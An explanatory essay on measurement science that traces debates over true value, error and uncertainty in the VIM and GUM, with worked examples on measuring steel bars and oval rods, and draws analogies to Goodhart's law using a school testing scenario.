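# True value and uncertainty in measurement science, and what the debate implies for defining Goodhart failure

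## What is a true value, and why does it matter for Goodhart's law?

Metrology is the science of measurement and its application. Metrologists long described measurement as an attempt to find the true value of the thing measured, and error as the difference between that value and the one the instrument gives. From 1993 to 2008, the field's international vocabulary defined error as the result of a measurement minus a true value. Ehrlich's *Overview and Rationale of the 3rd Edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology* gives both this definition and the one that replaced it. Outside some special cases, nobody can calculate error defined this way, because nobody knows the true value. For about fifty years, metrologists have argued over whether to keep the term "true value" in their basic definitions, and whether it refers to anything at all.

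Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually taken to mean that once people work to raise a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it stood for. Suppose a ministry wants children to understand mathematics and pays schools by their pupils' marks in a yearly test. Teachers drill the question types that come up every year, and marks rise but understanding does not improve. The standard diagnosis is that the proxy (the marks) has diverged from the true objective (understanding).

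Measurement error is $e = x - \tau$, where $x$ is the measured value and $\tau$ the true value. The corresponding gap for a proxy is $g = p - v$, where $p$ is the score on the proxy and $v$ is the amount of what the ministry really wanted. Any problem with $\tau$ probably affects $v$ too, and more severely, because a child's understanding is much harder to define than the length of a steel bar. The analogy is limited because $x$ and $\tau$ are lengths in the same unit, whereas understanding has no unit, so $p - v$ is only a metaphor until someone supplies a common scale. It also leaves out the school's stake in its score, which has no equivalent when measuring a bar.

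### The length of a steel bar

A machinist needs to know the length of a steel bar, about one metre long, to within a few micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre). The length is a quantity. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) wrote the third edition of the vocabulary (VIM3), and JCGM's *[VIM3] 1.1 quantity* defines a quantity as a property whose magnitude can be expressed as a number and a reference, usually a unit. The number and unit together, such as 1000.040 mm, are a value of the quantity.

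Steel grows by roughly 12 micrometres per metre for every degree Celsius, so "the length of the bar" does not specify a single length at this level of detail. The machinist has to choose a temperature, and settles on 20 °C. The length of this bar at 20 °C is now the measurand, the quantity the measurement is supposed to be about. (If the machinist needed only whole millimetres, the description could leave out the temperature.) Mari points out in *Evolution of 30 years of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM)* that the first edition of the vocabulary defined the measurand as the quantity *subjected* to measurement, and the third as the quantity *intended* to be measured. These quantities differ in a workshop at 23 °C, where the bar in the instrument is 36 micrometres longer than it would be at 20 °C, and the machinist wants the length at 20 °C.

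Five readings are 1000.042, 1000.038, 1000.040, 1000.038 and 1000.042 mm. For now, we take their mean, 1000.040 mm, as the measured value. The readings scatter because small influences, such as the pressure of a hand or a speck of dust, vary from one reading to the next. Metrologists call the resulting departures random error. The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation. Here the readings differ from the mean by 2, −2, 0, −2 and 2 micrometres, and the squares of these differences add up to 16. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of readings, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 2 micrometres. Averaging reduces random error. If the readings are independent, the standard deviation of the mean of five is $2/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.9 micrometres, and more readings would reduce it further.

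Taking more readings would not reveal the 36 micrometres of thermal expansion, because every reading includes them. An error that stays the same or varies predictably from one reading to the next is called systematic. The machinist has a thermometer and a figure for the expansion of steel, so can calculate this error and subtract it. The instrument may also have a systematic error of its own, which the machinist can find by calibration. As JCGM defines it, calibration first relates the instrument's indications to the known values of measurement standards, then uses that relation to turn later indications into results. The machinist therefore takes the instrument to a room at 20 °C and measures a reference bar certified as 1000.000 mm long. The instrument reads 1000.005 mm, which is 0.005 mm too high. If the instrument's error is the same in the workshop, the corrected value for the steel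 bar is 1000.040 − 0.036 − 0.005 = 999.999 mm.

The distinction between random and systematic error goes back at least to Carl Friedrich Gauss, whose 1820s treatise on combining observations opens with it. Walter Bich, a metrologist at Italy's national measurement institute, quotes the passage at length in *Measurement uncertainty* (2021) and shows that Gauss did not think the line was sharp. If the marks on an angle-measuring instrument are slightly uneven, someone who measures one angle repeatedly uses the same bad mark each time and gets a constant error. Someone who measures many different angles uses a different bad mark each time, so the same defect produces errors that look random. Gauss advised finding and removing the constant errors and tolerating the irregular ones.

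Gauss also judged an estimate by its mean squared error, and the algebra of that choice shows where the true value comes in. If $\hat\theta$ is the estimate, $\theta$ the true value and $E$ an average over imagined repetitions of the whole procedure, then

$$E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) + \big(E[\hat\theta]-\theta\big)^2 .$$

The first term on the right is the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and the machinist can estimate it from the readings alone. The second is the square of the systematic part, or bias. It depends on $\theta$, and the readings give no information about it. The machinist learned of the 5 micrometre bias only by measuring an object whose length somebody else had already certified.

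By the 1993 definition, the error of the final figure, 999.999 mm, is that figure minus a true value, which is a value consistent with the definition of the quantity, here the bar's length at 20 °C. The machinist does not have that value and never will. The broader 2008 definition makes error the measured value minus a *reference* value, which is whatever value people have accepted as the basis for comparison. According to a note in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.16 measurement error*, the error is known if the reference is a standard of negligible uncertainty or a value fixed by convention, but unknown if the reference is a true value. The workshop has examples of both. The instrument's error on the certified bar is known to be 5 micrometres, while the error of 999.999 mm as a statement about the steel bar is unknown. The machinist can still say how large that error might reasonably be, and that statement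 is the measurement uncertainty.

### Who writes the definitions

International organisations wrote these definitions. The oldest is the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name), an intergovernmental organisation at Sèvres, outside Paris. In the early 1980s it joined with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) to write a common terminology, and the first *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) came out in 1984. The second edition came out in 1993, as did the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which sets out how laboratories should calculate and report uncertainty.

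Seven organisations had prepared those two documents, and in 1997 they formed the JCGM to look after them, with the director of the BIPM in the chair. One of its working groups maintains the GUM and another the VIM, an arrangement that has mattered a good deal, because the two groups have not always agreed. An eighth organisation joined in 2005, and the third edition of the VIM came out in 2008; JCGM (2012) is the text with minor corrections. (ISO and the IEC issued the same vocabulary as their Guide 99, dated 2007, so some authors give that year instead.)

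The foreword to the draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) groups the eight members by type. Two are intergovernmental bodies for metrology (the BIPM and the OIML), two write standards (ISO and the IEC), and three are scientific unions (one each for chemistry, physics, and clinical chemistry and laboratory medicine). The eighth was the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, which joined in 2005 and represented the bodies that certify laboratories as competent. According to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, a successor with a wider remit took over its role on 1 January 2026.

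The JCGM's documents are recommendations that it has no power to enforce. It adopts them by consensus, which Mari explains using the standard-setters' own rule that no important party may maintain sustained opposition on substantial issues, though unanimity isn't required. Even so, ISO told the JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) that 747 standards refer to the GUM and 454 to the VIM. A change of wording in either document can therefore affect the paperwork of hospital laboratories and factories whose staff have never heard of the dispute behind it.

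The stated object of measurement in 1984 was to determine *the* value of a quantity, and in 1993 to determine *a* value. Since 2008, in JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.1 measurement*, it has been to obtain "one or more quantity values that can reasonably be attributed to a quantity". Mari draws attention to the change of verb. A value must already exist to be determined but not to be attributed, so the newer definition leaves room for people who believe in true values and for people who don't. The draft fourth edition does the same in its treatment of error and accuracy, where it refers to reference values and counts true values as one kind of them. At the January 2026 meeting the JCGM decided to put that draft to its members for a six-month vote.

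### Unknowable, plural, non-existent

People object to true values on three different grounds. Some say that a true value exists but nobody can know it, some say that there are several, and some say that there is none. Writers on both sides have confused these objections. Bich, who defends the concept, complains of critics who call true value and error "unknowable and thus useless", as if being unknowable made them useless.

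Being unknowable is the mildest of these defects. Bich's example is the mass of an electron at rest. Physicists believe this mass is one definite number, but they have only an estimate of it, and they put the probability at about 0.68 that the true mass lies within roughly three parts in ten billion of that estimate. The statement is coherent, and it presupposes a true mass because the probability is about where that mass lies. For the school test, the equivalent complaint would be that each child understands mathematics to some definite degree but no examiner can observe it directly. A claim that the marks have diverged from understanding would then be true or false even if nobody could check it.

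A quantity can have several true values when its definition is not specific enough, and better instruments cannot fix that. The end faces of a real bar are never perfectly flat or parallel, so the distance between them depends on where one measures. Suppose it ranges from 999.997 to 1000.001 mm. Every number in that range fits the description "the length of this bar at 20 °C" equally well, and only a more detailed description would narrow the choice. Bich gives everyday examples, including the length of a table and the distance from Varenna to Paris. "Understanding mathematics" is surely another example. An employer may take it to mean quick and accurate calculation, while a mathematician may take it to mean the ability to follow a proof.

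A reading can still be wrong when a quantity has many true values. A reading of 1000.030 mm is too long if it exceeds all of them, as it does here, but a reading of 1000.000 mm exceeds some and falls short of others, so whether it is too long or too short depends on which true value is used. Likewise, if students' marks rise while their skill at quick calculation and their grasp of proofs both fall, the marks no longer track understanding in either sense. If one of these skills rises and the other falls, whether the marks still track understanding depends on which sense a person has in mind.

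The most radical objection is that there is no true value. People usually trace it to the physicist Percy Bridgman, who argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is nothing more than the set of operations by which people apply it. Length measured with a rod and length measured with light signals are then strictly two concepts, and there is no further "length itself" for both to approximate. Bich thinks later metrologists read more into this than Bridgman meant, since Bridgman expected better measurements to reduce the vagueness. A more cautious position leaves open whether true values exist and does without them. JCGM's *[VIM3] 2.11 true quantity value* mentions approaches of this sort, which judge results by whether they are compatible with one another. A laboratory could work this way even if everyone in it believed in true values.

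For Goodhart's law, denying that a true objective exists and simply doing without one have much the same practical effect. Either way, the gap $p - v$ can't be defined without $v$, so anyone who reports that the marks have gone wrong has to say what else they departed from. This could be pupils' results on other tests or the judgement of examiners whose pay did not depend on the outcome.

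## Why did metrologists turn from error to uncertainty?

Gauss advised observers to remove their constant errors, then left those errors out of his mathematics. He wrote that once an observer has worked out the effect of a constant error and subtracted it, "it will be the same as if the errors had never occurred". Bich, who quotes the passage, points out that Gauss never mentions the remaining doubt about the correction. The machinist's correction for thermal expansion was 36 micrometres. If the thermometer was half a degree out, that correction was wrong by about 6 micrometres, and so were all five corrected readings. The standard deviation of their mean, 0.9 micrometres, does not reflect this error.

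For random errors, Gauss did have a complete answer. Suppose a result depends on several observed quantities whose independent random errors have standard deviations $m_1, m_2, \dots$, and let $\lambda_i$ be the change in the result for a unit change in the $i$-th quantity. If the errors are small, the standard deviation $M$ of the result satisfies

$$M^2 = \lambda_1^2 m_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 m_2^2 + \cdots$$

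Metrologists call this adding in quadrature. Two independent errors with standard deviations of 3 and 4 micrometres combine to give a standard deviation of 5 micrometres, not 7, because they often partly cancel. Gauss's formula has no term for a constant error that might remain after correction, so metrologists had to decide how to handle it.

### Adding the two kinds together

Some laboratories refused to add random and systematic uncertainties together. *Two Theories of Experimental Error* (Colclough, 1987), written from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, quotes a representative set of their rules. The experimenter reports three numbers: the corrected mean, a random uncertainty calculated from the scatter, and a systematic uncertainty built up from the largest value each constant error could have. The rules discourage a single total, and anyone who needs one must report it alongside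 the separate figures.

Customers usually wanted one number, though, and laboratories had various recipes for producing it. Muller (1978), in *Some second thoughts on error statements*, a personal paper by a physicist at the BIPM, gives an example that laboratories were using in certificates:

$$S_{\text{tot}} = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum (t\,s_i)^2} + \textstyle\sum L_j$$

Here the $s_i$ are standard deviations of random errors, $t$ is a multiplier chosen to give, say, 99.7% confidence, and the $L_j$ are maximum limits for the systematic errors. Muller complained that $S_{\text{tot}}$ has no clear statistical meaning. A maximum limit is vague, since a nervous experimenter can always make it larger. Adding limits directly guarantees that the total is also a limit, but the totals were unrealistically wide ("who could sell such a product", Muller asks), and a very wide interval can hide undiscovered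 errors.

The square root in the formula is also suspect, because it adds confidence intervals in quadrature, and in general only standard deviations combine that way. If two independent errors are each equally likely to lie anywhere between $-a$ and $a$, the interval ±0.95$a$ covers each of them 95% of the time. Quadrature gives ±1.34$a$ for their sum, but covering the sum 95% of the time takes ±1.55$a$. At 50% coverage, quadrature gives an interval about a fifth too wide. Variances of independent errors add exactly, whatever the shape of the distributions.

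It was also not always clear whether an error was random or systematic, as Gauss had noticed. Any random error left in the certified length of a reference bar shifts every measurement a customer makes with it by the same amount. Muller quotes a remark from a conference on fundamental constants that some errors are "random for one person and systematic for another".

Muller's remedy was to put a standard deviation on everything and use Gauss's rule throughout. If $n$ readings with standard deviation $s$ share an unknown shift, and the experimenter puts the standard deviation of that shift at $s_\alpha$, the variance of the corrected mean is

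$$u^2 = s_\alpha^2 + \frac{s^2}{n}.$$

Only the second term shrinks with more readings, as both camps agreed it should. Most of the later argument has been about where $s_\alpha$ comes from, which the formula doesn't specify.

### From a questionnaire to a guide

In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM), which supervises the BIPM, asked it to settle the matter with the national laboratories. The foreword to the GUM, whose current text is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), describes what followed. The BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted an internationally accepted procedure, but they disagreed on which one. (Muller had written his paper by September 1977 but held it back until the replies were due, to avoid influencing them.) The BIPM then called a meeting of experts from 11 national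 laboratories, who produced Recommendation INC-1 in 1980.

INC-1 has five short points. It sorts the components of uncertainty by how their values were obtained, with those from statistical methods in category A and those from any other means in category B. The experts warned that these categories do not simply match "random" and "systematic", and advised against the term "systematic uncertainty" because it can mislead. Each component in category A has an estimated variance, and each component in category B has a quantity that can be treated like a variance. The combined uncertainty follows from the usual rule for combining variances. Anyone who then multiplies the total, for safety or for a customer, must state the multiplier.

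The CIPM approved INC-1 at its October 1981 meeting, as recorded in *Expression des incertitudes expérimentales* (1981), and reaffirmed it in 1986. Because INC-1 was only an outline, the CIPM asked ISO to write a detailed guide. According to *Uncertainty of Measurement Results*, a short history from NIST, the United States' national measurement institute, the CIPM chose ISO because ISO could more easily reflect the needs of industry and commerce. NIST made the approach its own policy in October 1992, before the guide appeared in 1993. ISO reprinted the guide with corrections in 1995, and the JCGM reissued it with a few more in 2008.

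### The GUM's method

JCGM defines uncertainty as a parameter that characterises the "dispersion of the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand". The parameter is usually a standard deviation, and is then called the standard uncertainty, $u$. Uncertainty in this sense is not a kind of error. A result with a large uncertainty may by luck be almost exactly right, and an unrecognised systematic effect may make a result with a small uncertainty badly wrong.

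The calculation starts from a model of the measurement,

$$Y = f(X_1, X_2, \dots, X_N),$$

where $Y$ is the measurand and the $X_i$ are all the quantities that affect the result appreciably, including every correction. Putting the best estimates $x_i$ into $f$ gives the result $y$. A correction that happens to be zero still belongs in the model, because somebody may be unsure that it is zero.

Each $x_i$ then needs a standard uncertainty. A *Type A evaluation* gets it by statistical analysis of repeated observations, for example as $s/\sqrt{n}$ for a mean of $n$ independent readings. A *Type B evaluation* gets it in any other way, from earlier data, a handbook, a manufacturer's specification, a certificate or general experience. One of the GUM's examples is a certificate for a one-kilogram mass standard that gives an uncertainty of 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", so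 that $u$ is 80 micrograms. Often there are only limits. If a quantity lies somewhere within $a$ either side of its best estimate, and nothing favours one part of that range over another, the GUM's advice is to assume a rectangular distribution, in which every value in the range is equally probable. Its variance is

$$\int_{-a}^{a} \frac{x^2}{2a}\,dx = \frac{a^2}{3},$$

so the standard uncertainty is $a/\sqrt{3}$, or about $0.58a$.

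To combine these figures, the GUM approximates $f$ by a straight line near the best estimates. A small change in $x_i$ then changes $y$ by $c_i = \partial f/\partial x_i$ times as much. Squaring the total change and averaging gives the law of propagation of uncertainty, which for uncorrelated inputs is

$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2\,u^2(x_i).$$

As Bich remarks, this is Gauss's formula in different notation. The new step is to include Type B figures on the same terms as Type A figures.

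If the inputs are correlated, the cross terms in the square do not average to zero, and

$$u_c^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2 u^2(x_i) + 2\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{N} c_i c_j\,u(x_i)\,u(x_j)\,r(x_i,x_j),$$

where $r$ is the correlation coefficient, between −1 and 1. Leaving out the extra term can be a serious mistake. The GUM has an example in which a laboratory calibrates ten 1000-ohm resistors against one standard, whose standard uncertainty is 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. If the standard is off, all ten values are off in the same direction, so the uncertainties add up directly to 1 ohm. The formula without correlation gives 0.32 ohms. Correlation can also help. If the machinist compares the steel bar with a steel reference bar lying beside it, the two expand together and the temperature terms cancel.

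### The steel bar with its uncertainty

Suppose the machinist measures another one-metre bar with a coarser instrument, whose own readings do not change with temperature. The room is at 20 °C to within 1 °C either way. The model is

$$Y = R + C - K(T - 20\ ^{\circ}\mathrm{C}),$$

where $R$ is the mean reading, $C$ is the correction from the instrument's calibration certificate, $T$ is the bar's temperature, and $K$ is the bar's expansion per degree. The rough figure of 12 micrometres used earlier is more precisely 11.5. (The expansion figure is itself slightly uncertain, but it multiplies a temperature difference whose best estimate is zero, so to this approximation it adds nothing.)

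Ten readings have a standard deviation of 6 micrometres, so the standard deviation of their mean is $6/\sqrt{10}$, or 1.9 micrometres. The certificate gives an uncertainty of 4 micrometres with a multiplier of 2, so the standard uncertainty is 2 micrometres. For the temperature, the rectangular rule gives $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58 °C, and multiplying by 11.5 micrometres per °C gives 6.6 micrometres.

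| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty (µm) | Square (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ten readings | Type A | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Calibration certificate | Type B | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Room temperature | Type B | 6.6 | 44.1 |
| Combined | | 7.2 | 51.7 |

Many users want an interval, which the GUM lets them obtain by multiplying $u_c$ by a coverage factor $k$, usually between 2 and 3. With $k = 2$, the machinist reports the length as $y$ ± 14 micrometres. If the distribution is roughly normal (bell-shaped), an interval with $k = 2$ covers about 95% of it. Here the flat distribution for temperature dominates, and on the stated assumptions the interval covers closer to 98%. Kacker, Sommer and Kessel (2007) recount in *Evolution of modern approaches to express uncertainty in measurement* that limitations of the GUM led the JCGM to draft a supplement with an alternative method. This method uses computer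 simulation to carry whole distributions through the model, whereas the original carries only their standard deviations.

Temperature accounts for 85% of the variance, so taking more readings would help little. A thousand readings would reduce the combined uncertainty only from 7.2 to 6.9 micrometres, whereas knowing the temperature to a tenth of a degree would reduce it to 2.8.

The formula that Muller criticised gives almost the same answer in this case. For ten readings and 99.7% confidence, $t$ is about 4.1, which gives 7.8 micrometres for the random part. Adding 4 for the certificate and 11.5 for the temperature gives 23 micrometres, compared with 22 from the GUM's method with $k = 3$. But the GUM's result is easier to reuse. A customer who uses the bar to calibrate something else can divide 22 by 3, recover the 7.2, and use it as an input to the next calculation. The customer can't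 do that with the 23, because it is part confidence interval and part worst case.

The rectangular distribution is the weakest step in the calculation. Muller thought it was a device "suggested in desperation" and gave a counterexample that fits this room rather well. If the temperature swings smoothly back and forth between its limits, it spends more time near them than in the middle, and its standard deviation is $a/\sqrt{2}$, larger than the rectangular distribution gives. The interval for the bar would then be ±17 micrometres. If the machinist instead thinks that temperatures near 20 °C are more likely, and assumes a triangular distribution with the same limits, the interval is ±11 micrometres. Muller advised assuming no particular shape and estimating the standard deviation directly, for instance by asking what range should contain the true value about 70% of the time.

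The calculation doesn't use a true value. Its inputs are ten readings, a certificate, an expansion figure and the machinist's judgment of a thermostat. The GUM's claim to have separated uncertainty from true value is based on calculations like this one.

### A standard deviation for something that does not vary

Suppose the room stays at 20.6 °C all day. The bar is then about 7 micrometres too long in every reading, however many the machinist takes. The frequency interpretation defines an event's probability as the proportion of times it happens in a long run of repetitions. The temperature error is the same in every repetition here, so its standard deviation is zero. But the machinist knows only that the temperature is between 19 and 21 °C, and so is still uncertain about the error.

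That doubt can have a standard deviation if probability measures a person's degree of belief. The GUM explains this with a bet. A rational bettor can choose to receive a small prize either if an event occurs or if it does not. A bettor with no preference has a probability of 0.5 for the event. The machinist could bet in this way on whether the room is above 20 °C, even though the answer is already fixed. The 6.6 micrometres in the table describes what the machinist knows about the room, whose temperature may not be varying at all.

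Colclough examines one way to keep using frequencies. The error of one barometer is constant, but somebody picked that barometer from a population of similar ones whose errors vary. Colclough accepts that experimenters may treat this variation as random, and thinks that traditional practice was too quick to call such errors systematic. But the population may well read high on average, and the scatter of its errors doesn't reveal the average error, which is again an unknown constant.

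Degree of belief also explains why the GUM classifies methods of evaluation rather than errors. The 2 micrometres on the machinist's certificate may have come from scatter in the calibration laboratory's readings. If so, the laboratory obtained the figure by a Type A evaluation, while the machinist, who copies it from the certificate, obtains it by a Type B evaluation. The machinist need not decide whether the component is random or systematic, since the law of propagation treats it the same way in either case. A Type B evaluation based on an experienced guess may well be more reliable than a Type A evaluation based on few readings, because a standard deviation calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from three readings by about 52%.

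Colclough argued that Muller's use of Gauss's rule begged the question, because it treats the unknown shift as a random variable that averages zero, and whether anyone may do so was the point in dispute. People who use degrees of belief normally start with a rough opinion and let data correct it. By its nature, a systematic error is one for which no such data will arrive, so the rough opinion is final. Colclough thought this could lead to uncertainties that are too small. If two constant errors each have limits of ±$a$, the traditional total is ±2$a$, but someone who treats both as random will report about ±1.41$a$. If both errors lie near the same limit, almost every repetition of the experiment will fall outside the reported range.

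This criticism is fair if uncertainty means the largest error that a particular experiment could conceivably have, as Colclough chose to define it. The GUM aims for a realistic figure rather than a safe one. Overstating uncertainty can lead people to buy needlessly expensive instruments or throw away good products, and a laboratory that uses somebody else's result needs the best available estimate of its uncertainty. It is also doubtful that limits are more objective. Colclough concedes that literal maximum limits are often absurdly large, and that setting plausible ones usually takes judgement. Both camps therefore rely on opinion for the limits, and the GUM also requires an opinion about how probable the values between them are.

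### Two readings of probability in one guide

The main objection to the GUM comes from people who favor degrees of belief and think it does not go far enough. In the table, the 6.6 micrometres for temperature expresses what the machinist knows. The 1.9 micrometres for the readings estimates how widely the means would scatter if the machinist took many sets of ten readings. The GUM adds the squares of these two figures and calls both interpretations of probability "recognized". Bich considers these interpretations completely different concepts, one belonging to the instrument and the other to a state of mind.

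The mixture causes practical trouble when there are few readings, because their standard deviation is then unreliable and tends to be too low. Statisticians track this reliability with degrees of freedom, which equal $n - 1$ for $n$ readings. To treat all components alike, the GUM also has users assign degrees of freedom to Type B figures. Someone who thinks such a figure could be 25% out gives it 8 degrees of freedom. Bich finds this artificial and unconvincing, because a standard deviation that expresses an opinion is not an estimate of some truer standard deviation.

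The consistent course, in Bich's view, is to convert the other way and turn the scatter of the readings into a statement of belief too. For normally distributed readings and no earlier information, this gives

$$u = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n-3}}\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With ten readings, the machinist's Type A figure rises from 1.9 to 2.2 micrometres, and the combined figure only from 7.2 to 7.3. With five readings the Type A figure grows by 41%, and with four by 73%. With three or fewer, the formula gives no value.

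The JCGM's working group on the GUM, convened by Bich, set out to revise the guide. According to Bich's report on the preparations, the group put a questionnaire on the web before drafting, to collect as many opinions as possible. The attempt to move the GUM towards degrees of belief failed in 2014 because the guide's users rejected it. They objected that the new Type A uncertainties were too large, and that the formula needs more than three readings when most calibration laboratories take two or three. Bich replies that the existing uncertainties are too small, and that a laboratory with three readings really relies on long experience of how the instrument behaves, and takes the new readings mainly to check that nothing has gone wrong. Bich was on the losing side, but the objections he reports are easy to believe, since a laboratory that adopted the formula would have had to quote larger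 uncertainties for the same work. The 2008 text, which contains both interpretations of probability, stayed in force.

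## Does a measured quantity have a single true value?

The machinist's table of uncertainties had no row for the bar's uneven end faces. If they make its length vary over a range of 4 micrometres, as they did for the first bar, the rectangular rule gives a standard uncertainty of $2/\sqrt{3}$, or 1.2 micrometres. Adding that row would raise the combined uncertainty only from 7.2 to 7.3 micrometres, so the machinist can leave it out. In a better laboratory, where the other uncertainties are smaller, it might be the largest row in the table.

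Many metrologists conclude from cases like this that most measured quantities have no single true value, because every practical definition leaves something out, so more than one value fits the definition.

### A sheet of material and a micrometer

JCGM illustrates this argument with an example in Annex D of the GUM. The measurand is the thickness of a given sheet of material at a specified temperature. Someone brings the sheet close to that temperature and measures it at one place with a micrometer, a gauge that grips an object between two faces. The micrometer measures something more specific than the measurand: the thickness at that place, at the sheet's actual temperature, and under the pressure of the gauge. JCGM calls this the realized quantity.

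The experimenter corrects the reading for the micrometer's calibration, the temperature and the slight squashing of the sheet. If the corrections are right, the result is the thickness this spot would have at the specified temperature with nothing pressing on it. That value completely satisfies the description of the measurand. The description doesn't mention a place, so a value from another spot would satisfy it too, though it would probably be different.

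JCGM infers that the "true" value itself has an uncertainty, which one can estimate by measuring the sheet in several places. Every measurand has some "intrinsic" uncertainty like this. Specifying the place would not eliminate it for the sheet, because the description also omits the humidity, the barometric pressure and the way the sheet is supported. JCGM treats a measurement that reaches this minimum uncertainty as the best possible measurement of that measurand. Reducing the uncertainty further requires a fuller definition. Two laboratories may also disagree solely because the definition is incomplete, for example if one measures near the edge of the sheet and the other in the middle.

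The drafters of VIM3 coined the term "definitional uncertainty" for this minimum, as Ehrlich, Dybkaer and Wöger (2007) explain in *Evolution of philosophy and description of measurement (preliminary rationale for VIM3)*. Ehrlich chaired the working group on the vocabulary, and the paper gives the reasoning behind a late draft.

Annex D also explains why the GUM avoids the phrase "true value". The vocabulary of the time defined a measurand as a *particular* quantity, meaning a definite one. JCGM therefore regards the word "true" as redundant, just as "the true height of the tower" means no more than "the height of the tower". JCGM then adds that a unique true value is "only an idealized concept". These two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if many thicknesses satisfy the description of the sheet, "the value of the measurand" is just as ambiguous as "the true value of the measurand".

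Leaving out the word "true" has also misled readers. The metrologist Franco Pavese describes true value as a concept "abandoned by GUM" (Pavese, 2008, in *Subjectively- vs. Objectively-Based Uncertainty Evaluation in Metrology and Testing*). Ehrlich and colleagues stress that the GUM drops only the word and keeps the concept under the name "value". They concede that this causes serious confusion, because the GUM also uses "value" in its ordinary sense of any number with a unit.

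### A rod that is not quite round

The size of the definitional uncertainty is easiest to see with a rod whose cross-section is slightly oval. Suppose its diameter runs from 10.00 to 10.02 mm, depending on the direction in which one measures, and a customer asks for "the diameter". Every value in that range fits the request. The half-width of the range is 10 micrometres, so if nothing favours one direction over another, the rectangular rule gives

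$$u_{\text{def}} = \frac{10}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 5.8\ \text{micrometres}.$$

Adding this in quadrature to the standard uncertainty of the instrument gives the combined figures below.

| Instrument (µm) | Definition (µm) | Combined (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8 | 50.3 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.5 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Replacing the 5-micrometre instrument with one ten times better reduces the combined uncertainty by only about a quarter, and a perfect instrument would do no better than 5.8. (The rectangular rule is a little generous here. The diameter of an oval changes slowly near its longest and shortest directions, so a randomly chosen direction is more likely to give a value near the limits than one in the middle. For a smooth oval the figure is $10/\sqrt{2}$, or 7.1 micrometres.)

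The customer can remove nearly all of this by asking a more specific question. For a slightly oval rod, the diameter at an angle $\varphi$ from the longest direction is very nearly

$$D(\varphi) = 10.01 + 0.01\cos 2\varphi \ \text{mm}.$$

If the customer wants the *largest* diameter, the machinist turns the rod in the instrument until the reading peaks at 10.02 mm. The alignment need not be exact, since a direction 5 degrees off the peak gives a reading only 0.15 micrometres too small. If the customer wants the *mean* diameter, the machinist can measure in any two directions at right angles and average the readings. The two cosine terms cancel, leaving 10.01 mm. With the better instrument, the standard uncertainty is now roughly 0.5 micrometres for the largest diameter and 0.35 micrometres for the mean, if the errors of the two averaged readings are independent.

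The choice of definition depends on what the rod is for. A customer who has to push it through a hole needs the largest diameter, while one who wants to estimate its weight needs something like the mean. These two values differ by 10 micrometres, about twenty times the new uncertainty. Two laboratories that used different definitions without saying so would therefore appear to contradict each other, even if neither had made a mistake.

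Even these definitions are incomplete. "Mean diameter" could be the average over all directions or the diameter of a circle with the same area as the cross-section. For this rod the two differ by about 7 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), too little to matter in a workshop. Temperature matters more, since a 10 mm steel rod widens by about 0.1 micrometres for each degree of warming. The diameter probably also varies along the rod. A more detailed definition reduces the uncertainty that comes from the definition itself. JCGM advises defining the measurand in enough detail that the remaining uncertainty is negligible compared with the accuracy required, though it admits that this is not always practicable.

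A ministry could likewise define "understanding mathematics" as the average of a calculation score and a proof score, which would give each child a single value. But this definition weights the two scores equally, and a parent who cares only about proofs has no reason to accept that. The machinist also has an advantage over the ministry, because the rod's candidate diameters are all in millimetres, so the machinist can say how far apart they are before anyone chooses one.

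### True value in the vocabulary

The idea of plural "true values" predates VIM3, which hardly changed the definition. Ehrlich compares the two versions. In 1993 a true value was a "value consistent with the definition of a given particular quantity", and in 2008 it became a "quantity value consistent with the definition of a quantity". The 1993 definition of error also referred to *a* true value, which leaves room for more than one.

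Pavese calls the definition a tautology that is useless in practice. It certainly doesn't help a laboratory, because the only way to check whether 10.013 mm is consistent with the definition of a rod's diameter is to measure the rod. But it matters to the argument about uniqueness, because it makes the number of true values depend on how detailed a description is. An incomplete description therefore has several true values almost automatically. Anyone who thinks of the true value as the one number the object really has, however it is described, should object to the definition itself rather than to the reasoning from it.

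The main change in 2008 to the JCGM's entry for *true quantity value* (VIM3, entry 2.11) was in the notes, one of which describes three ways of thinking about measurement. In the "Error Approach", a quantity has one true value, which in practice nobody can know. In the "Uncertainty Approach", a quantity has a set of true values because its definition has limited detail, and nobody can know this set either. The third way does without true values.

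The set of true values is unknowable even for the rod, because a real machinist would have had to measure the limits of 10.00 and 10.02 mm too. In a 2014 annotation, JCGM gives two reasons why the set cannot be known: the model behind the measurement may be wrong, and somebody may have made a mistake in carrying out the measurement.

Another note makes an exception for fundamental constants, such as the mass of the electron, which JCGM takes to have a single true value. As far as physicists know, all electrons have the same mass, so it doesn't matter which electron one means or where it is. Ehrlich and colleagues add small counts as another exception. A purse can hold exactly seven coins, and describing the purse or the coins in more detail would not change that number.

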